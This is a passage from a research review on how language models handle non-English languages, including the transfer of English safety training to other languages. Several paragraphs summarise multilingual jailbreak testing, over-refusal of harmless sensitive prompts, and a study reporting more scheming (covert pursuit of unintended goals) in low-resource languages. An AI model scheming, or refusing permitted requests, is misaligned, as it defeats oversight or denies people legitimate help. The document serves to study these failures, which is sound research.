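All of these models had learned to reason mainly in English, so the losses may only reflect a lack of training in other languages. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, tested this at Cohere by training two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model from the same base and on the same data, one with reasoning in English only and the other with reasoning machine-translated into 44 languages. The second version used the language of the prompt more than 93% of the time on every benchmark.

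Outside English, the second version lost at most about three points on five of the six benchmarks. On open-ended writing, for example, it scored 85.8 against 85.3. On the sixth, advanced maths, accuracy fell from 18.6% to 11.1%. Forcing a different small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to reason in the user's language by writing the opening of its reasoning lowered its scores by about 12 points on both open-ended writing and advanced maths. Asking it to do so in the prompt had almost no effect on the language it used for advanced maths.

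So most of the advantage of English reasoning seems to come from training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* likewise cites work that moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss. It is less clear that reasoning in the user's language improves quality. Mofakhami and colleagues expected it to help with local knowledge, but their English-reasoning model scored slightly higher on questions about local culture (42.6% against 39.8%). This may be partly because the translated reasoning still followed the thinking of an English original. The clearer benefit is that users can read and check the reasoning.

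These comparisons don't show which language, if any, the hidden layers use. A model that writes its reasoning in Thai could still use English internally before producing each Thai word.

### Losing the word in the last layers

A model can arrive at the right meaning internally and still fail to produce the right word. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, measured how often this happens when models translate single words. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and used the logit lens to read the last ten layers. If a layer before the final one showed the right meaning in any language other than the source, they counted the task as solved internally. They then calculated the share of wrong final answers where the task had been solved internally.

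That share was above half for 65% of language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama, where it reached 91% for Spanish to Marathi. When the target was Marathi, correct words in other languages appeared in the middle layers and faded towards the final layers, but no correct Marathi word replaced them. A French word did replace them when the target was French. A 70-billion-parameter Llama found the right meaning about as often as the small one, but turned it into the right word more often.

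The method probably overstates the problem. It counts a middle-layer word as correct if it matches in any of dozens of languages, at any of several layers, while the final answer has to be right in one language. The task instructions were also in English, which may have made English words more likely in the middle layers. Even so, English made up only 31% of the correct middle-layer words in Aya and 49% in Llama, and most of the rest were in other widely used languages.

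These failures could happen without an English pivot. A model still has to convert a language-neutral concept into a Marathi word, and a model trained on little Marathi may not have learned that word. Researchers could check whether the model produces the word when it continues ordinary Marathi text. If it does, the model has learned the word and the conversion is at fault; otherwise, the training data is the more likely cause.

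In other cases the model knows the language well but answers in a different one. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found in *LINGUAMAP* that Qwen-3-32B answered multiple-choice exam questions in the language of the prompt only 45% of the time, averaged over six languages. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language, this fell to 8%, while accuracy rose from 52% to 61%. Users who give instructions in English often want a reply in English, so the 8% figure exaggerates the fault, but the 45% figure is harder to excuse.

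Logit lens results suggest a possible explanation. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55, when the requested language began to gain. When the instructions were in English, the requested language never caught up. This agrees with the patching experiments on Gemma, where the specific target language also appeared late. But BLOOM-7.1B, an older multilingual model, showed almost no English in its layers and still answered in the wrong language about a third of the time on the same exam questions. BLOOM is a weak model that got few of the questions right, so its language errors may have a different cause, but a leaning towards English can't be necessary for a model to answer in the wrong language.

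Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B, using a small set of business questions with reasoning in the language of the question. On other exam subjects, with English instructions, the share of answers in the right language rose from 8% to 99.6%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Retraining the whole model gave similar results, while retraining randomly chosen layers nearly destroyed the model's accuracy. The middle layers still leaned towards English, as expected, because the researchers had not retrained them.

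The same English-leaning middle layers can support answers that are almost always in the right language, so the lean alone doesn't cause wrong-language answers. It may make them more likely when the last layers are poorly trained to produce the right language. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse effect when they removed the language directions from the upper layers, which made models stop keeping to the user's language. Tamo and colleagues tested only languages that are fairly well represented in training text, so their fix may not help with Marathi, where the model may lack the word itself.

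### An English accent

A correct answer in the right language can still read like a translation. This is hard to judge from one sentence, because a phrase that is fine once becomes odd when a model uses it constantly. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) therefore had six models describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, and compared the collected descriptions with what people had written on the same topics in each language.

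For vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P gives the frequency of each word in human text, Q its frequency in the model's text, and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Identical word frequencies give zero. For grammar, they turned each sentence into a tree of its grammatical relations and measured how much the model's collection of trees differed from the human one.

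Llama-3.1's vocabulary score exceeded the score between two sets of human texts by about twice as much in Chinese and French as in English. The scores were 33.3 against 25.9 in Chinese, 31.5 against 24.3 in French, and 26.8 against 23.1 in English. The grammar scores can't be compared across languages in this way, but Guo and colleagues also counted specific grammatical patterns. In equal-sized samples, a pronoun followed by an auxiliary and a verb, as in "they were married", occurred 175 times in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Llama's Chinese. Llama also joined adjectives with "and" much more often than Chinese writers do.

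The accent is real, but it need not come from layers that lean towards English. Models are trained on a lot of translated text and may have learned to write like it. The Chinese-made Qwen models wrote less natural Chinese than Llama did, which favours this explanation, and Guo and colleagues suspect that synthetic text in Qwen's training data is the cause. They also reduced the accent by training models to prefer original Chinese answers over versions translated into English and back. On question answering, this lowered Llama's grammar score from 12.2 to 9.4 (lower is more natural), although its vocabulary score hardly changed. This shows that training can change the accent, but it doesn't show what caused it.

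A follow-up, *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026), tested more directly whether model output resembles translation. It trained a classifier to tell original speeches in the European Parliament from human translations, using features such as sentence length and the frequency of small grammatical words. The classifier labelled 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German texts and 38% of Llama-3.3-70B's as translated, and Spanish results were similar. The models avoided rare words typical of translation, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but, like translators, used the common word *auch* ("also") less than native writers. A German reader who looked at individual sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated, which fits the idea that the resemblance to translation lies more in how often certain words are used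 than in mistakes.

Greek and Pashto output seemed less translated than German or Spanish output. If models relied on English most in the languages with the least training text, Pashto output should have seemed the most translated. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on less translated text in Greek and Pashto, which would again point to the training data. English patterns may also carry over more easily into German than into Pashto because German is more similar to English. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of internal translation from those of translated training text, and propose testing models whose training data is public.

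Culture is harder to measure than grammar. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in English and five other European languages. Baluta, a professional language assessor, found that responses often used culturally neutral templates where a local writer would include local detail. But the responses also differed between languages, so they were not just copies of one English original. Romanian stories used natural imagery typical of Romanian prose, and when a prompt was ambiguous, Claude pointed this out in German but picked a meaning in Spanish without mentioning the ambiguity. These findings are one person's judgements of 216 responses. Training a model to suit everyone could also produce bland answers without any English pivot.

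## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

Developers do most of their safety training in English, but people use the resulting models in many languages. A model that has learned to refuse an English request for help with fraud may or may not refuse the same request in Swahili. Researchers call the degree to which trained behaviour appears in other languages the cross-lingual transfer of alignment. If a model represents meaning in a space that all its languages share, as the patching experiments suggest, there is a simple argument that transfer should work:

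1. A harmful request produces a similar middle-layer vector in every language.
2. Training in English changes how the model responds to that vector, not just how it responds to English words.
3. The last layers can turn the new response into text in any language.

The argument can fail if the model maps a language poorly into the shared space, so that harmful requests in that language look much like ordinary ones. It can also fail if the late layers that produce the answer work differently for each language, because the model might then detect the harm and still not refuse.

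Safety training in English should transfer to other languages whether a model's shared representation space is language-neutral or leans towards English. Successful transfer is therefore evidence for shared representations, but not for a latent English pivot.

### Training away toxic text

The clearest case of transfer comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024). Earlier work had found that training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages. Li and colleagues instead trained models to continue a text without becoming toxic. Their training data, all in English, consisted of 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the other.

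They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages including Chinese, Arabic and Korean, and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often an automatic scorer rated at least one of the 25 as toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% |
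| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, very likely because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters. All six models wrote slightly less fluent text afterwards. Tamo and colleagues found almost no English in BLOOM-7.1B's layers, yet its toxicity fell by a larger proportion than Llama-2's. Transfer from English therefore doesn't seem to require a model's layers to favor English.

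To find out why the training transferred, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Part of each layer is a set of neurons, which together add

Σⱼ σ(kⱼ·x) vⱼ

to the residual stream when a vector x arrives. The key kⱼ determines which inputs activate neuron j, the value vⱼ is what the neuron adds, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The researchers trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction for toxicity, and took the 100 neurons whose values pointed most nearly that way. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts, out of 196,608 neurons in the whole model.

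Several of the 36 neurons promoted words with related meanings in many languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. After the English training, their activity fell in all 17 languages. Manually reducing their activity cut the average toxicity score across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is good evidence that English training worked partly through shared neurons. But the researchers used English text to find the neurons, so they would have missed any that matter in only one other language.

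Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues could partly predict the size of the drop in each language from its sentence retrieval accuracy (r = 0.73), which measures how often a sentence's vector is closest to that of its English translation. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how well a language maps into the shared space. However, the languages where toxicity fell least also had little training text, the same confound that makes it hard to attribute poor answers to the English pivot. The toxicity scorer also didn't cover low-resource languages, where transfer would probably be worst.

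### Recognising harm in other languages

Refusing is probably harder to transfer than avoiding toxic words, because the model has to recognise a harmful request and then write something quite different from what the user asked for. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for a shared refusal signal in 14 languages. For each language, they subtracted a model's average vector for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones. The resulting directions were roughly parallel across languages. Adding the English, German or Thai direction to the residual stream made three models refuse more harmful requests in almost every language, though less so in Yoruba.

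The German and Thai directions worked about as well as the English one. Like the result with the averaged vectors for "book", this is equally consistent with an English-leaning space and a language-neutral one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals fail in other languages because the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly in them. In Llama-3.1, their separation score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But the score for Yoruba was higher than for German, at 0.32, even though the model refused far less reliably in Yoruba, so poor separation can't be the whole explanation.

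Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in their set. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a Qwen2.5 model. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions differed substantially from it. Adding the English direction strengthened refusals almost completely in Belarusian but only partly in the other two languages.

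A model that answers a harmful request may have missed the harm or may have detected it without acting on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to tell these apart in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers built a harmfulness direction v from high-resource languages and scored each prompt's vector h by

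s = h·v.

They measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC stayed above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the models often failed to refuse. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages, as if they fell short of a threshold that English prompts reach. Adding more of the direction restored many of the missing refusals.

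The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the comparison with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. (A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be one.) They trained a classifier on a model's vectors for English prompts and applied it to translations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC scores included:

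| Language | Obviously harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

So the signal that Aziz and colleagues found may be fairly crude in low-resource languages, good enough to distinguish a request about bombs from one about recipes but not to make finer judgements. Poor translation might explain some of this, because machine translation easily spoils a prompt that is harmless only because of a double meaning. Balani and Panda checked by translating the prompts back into English. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, yet accuracy fell far more in Telugu. This is some evidence against translation errors as the cause, although a single mistranslated word could reverse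 a prompt's meaning without changing the overall match much. With only nine languages besides English, they also couldn't separate the effect of scarce training text from that of splitting words into many tokens.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, is more pessimistic still. It compares the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts, r(en), with the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, r(ℓ). The share of the English signal that survives is

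r(en)·r(ℓ) / r(en)·r(en).

This was below 10% in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture gave almost the same vectors as the literal translations, so unfamiliar cultural references are unlikely to be the main problem.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues. In Qwen2.5, the Swahili figure was about −1%, meaning harmful prompts scored slightly lower along the English direction than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored clearly higher in every low-resource language they tested, including Swahili, and one of their models was also a Qwen2.5. The two groups used different prompts, which may explain the discrepancy. Until someone runs both tests on the same prompts, it seems too early to conclude that the harm signal is intact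 in low-resource languages or that it is almost absent.

### From recognising harm to refusing

The late layers can also keep safety training from carrying over. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. A classifier could identify a prompt's language from the vectors at layer 1 with 99.6% accuracy, which fell to 40% at layer 11 and returned to 96% by layer 18. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90, though the English signal was stronger.

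The change that produces a refusal came later and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks, known as experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but hardly at all by layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan think this divergence could explain why refusals fail in some languages, but they haven't shown that it causes the failures. When they strengthened the shared signal at every step of the model's writing, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously gone along with and only 4% of harmless ones.

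The logit lens showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9 while the model was answering in Indian languages. But the model also wrote its reasoning almost entirely in Latin script, apparently in English, so these may be words it was about to write rather than evidence of a latent English pivot.

Other studies that looked inside models found similar results. *Minionese* (2026) reports that models often encode that a request is harmful but don't refuse it, and that in the very lowest-resource languages they can fail to detect the harm. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced chains of neurons that were active together on harmful requests. The model refused more reliably in languages that shared more of these chains with English, though those languages probably also had more training text. Retraining under 1% of the parameters, chosen along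 these chains, improved refusals in several languages, which suggests that the chains are a useful place to intervene.

In actual training runs, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also found that English-only refusal training didn't ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that safety training made answers to harmless prompts on sensitive subjects less useful, and that the drop was larger in most of the other languages tested than in English. Those languages often had weaker protection as well.

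### Official tests of safeguards

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test that Singapore's AI safety institute led in 2025 with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. The testers gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around a model's rules. Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of the English results.

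The gaps between languages don't closely follow the amount of training data. Safeguards against jailbreaks were weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese and Korean, as well as in Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. English responses often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway. A model that writes better English may also give more useful help with requests it should refuse.

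A model can look safer in a language because it understands that language poorly. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four small models could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0–48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. They gave fewer harmful answers in those languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%). But genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful answers in English and only 23.3–60.8% in the other languages tested, where more of the non-harmful answers were failures to produce anything usable.

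Both models in the joint test are now old, and most languages had a single run and few reviewers. The AI judge also disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, so automatic scoring needs checking. Vij and colleagues examined only the models' behaviour, so their results can't show whether a failure to refuse comes from poor recognition or from the late layers. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) has the same limitation. It found more scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, in low-resource languages. It suggests that safety training carries over weakly to those languages, but acknowledges that mistranslated instructions may contribute.

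### Tone and political stance

Models also express different values in different languages when responding to requests they have no reason to refuse. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its responses expressed, and the researchers grouped values that often occurred together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

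Claude leaned towards warmth, deference, brevity and polished, confident answers in Arabic, and towards rigour, caution, depth and openness about uncertainty in English. Two people asking about the same business plan in Hindi and Russian might get different impressions of how good it is. Of the 20 languages, Claude was most cautious in English, as one would expect if training for caution carried over only partly to other languages. But conversational norms and differences in training text could produce the same pattern, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet know the cause. Claude may also recognise some values more readily in one language than in another, which would affect the labels. Anthropic had already reported differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

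Political stance also varies between languages, but the amount depends on the model and the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on the same questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, while a Mistral model did so only 50.0% of the time. The Mistral model voted yes on 17% of questions in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers.

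*Navigating the Political Compass* (2025) tested 15 models and found that the prompt's language strongly affected their apparent ideology. But The Argument, an online magazine, found that models gave mostly the same liberal, secular answers in six languages, including ones whose speakers often disagree with them. Both findings can be true if language changes a model's answers, but not by very much. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) assigned models political personas and tested them in 14 languages. Changing the language often shifted their scores by 0.5–0.8 points on a political compass, but a left-libertarian persona still scored closer to its own region than to the authoritarian right. The paper suggests that models use broadly the same political map in every language, but this is a guess based on their answers.

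Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered models' political answers towards other positions in several languages by changing the models' internal vectors. This suggests that the models have a political representation that researchers can influence across languages, but it doesn't explain why the models' unsteered answers differ from one language to another.
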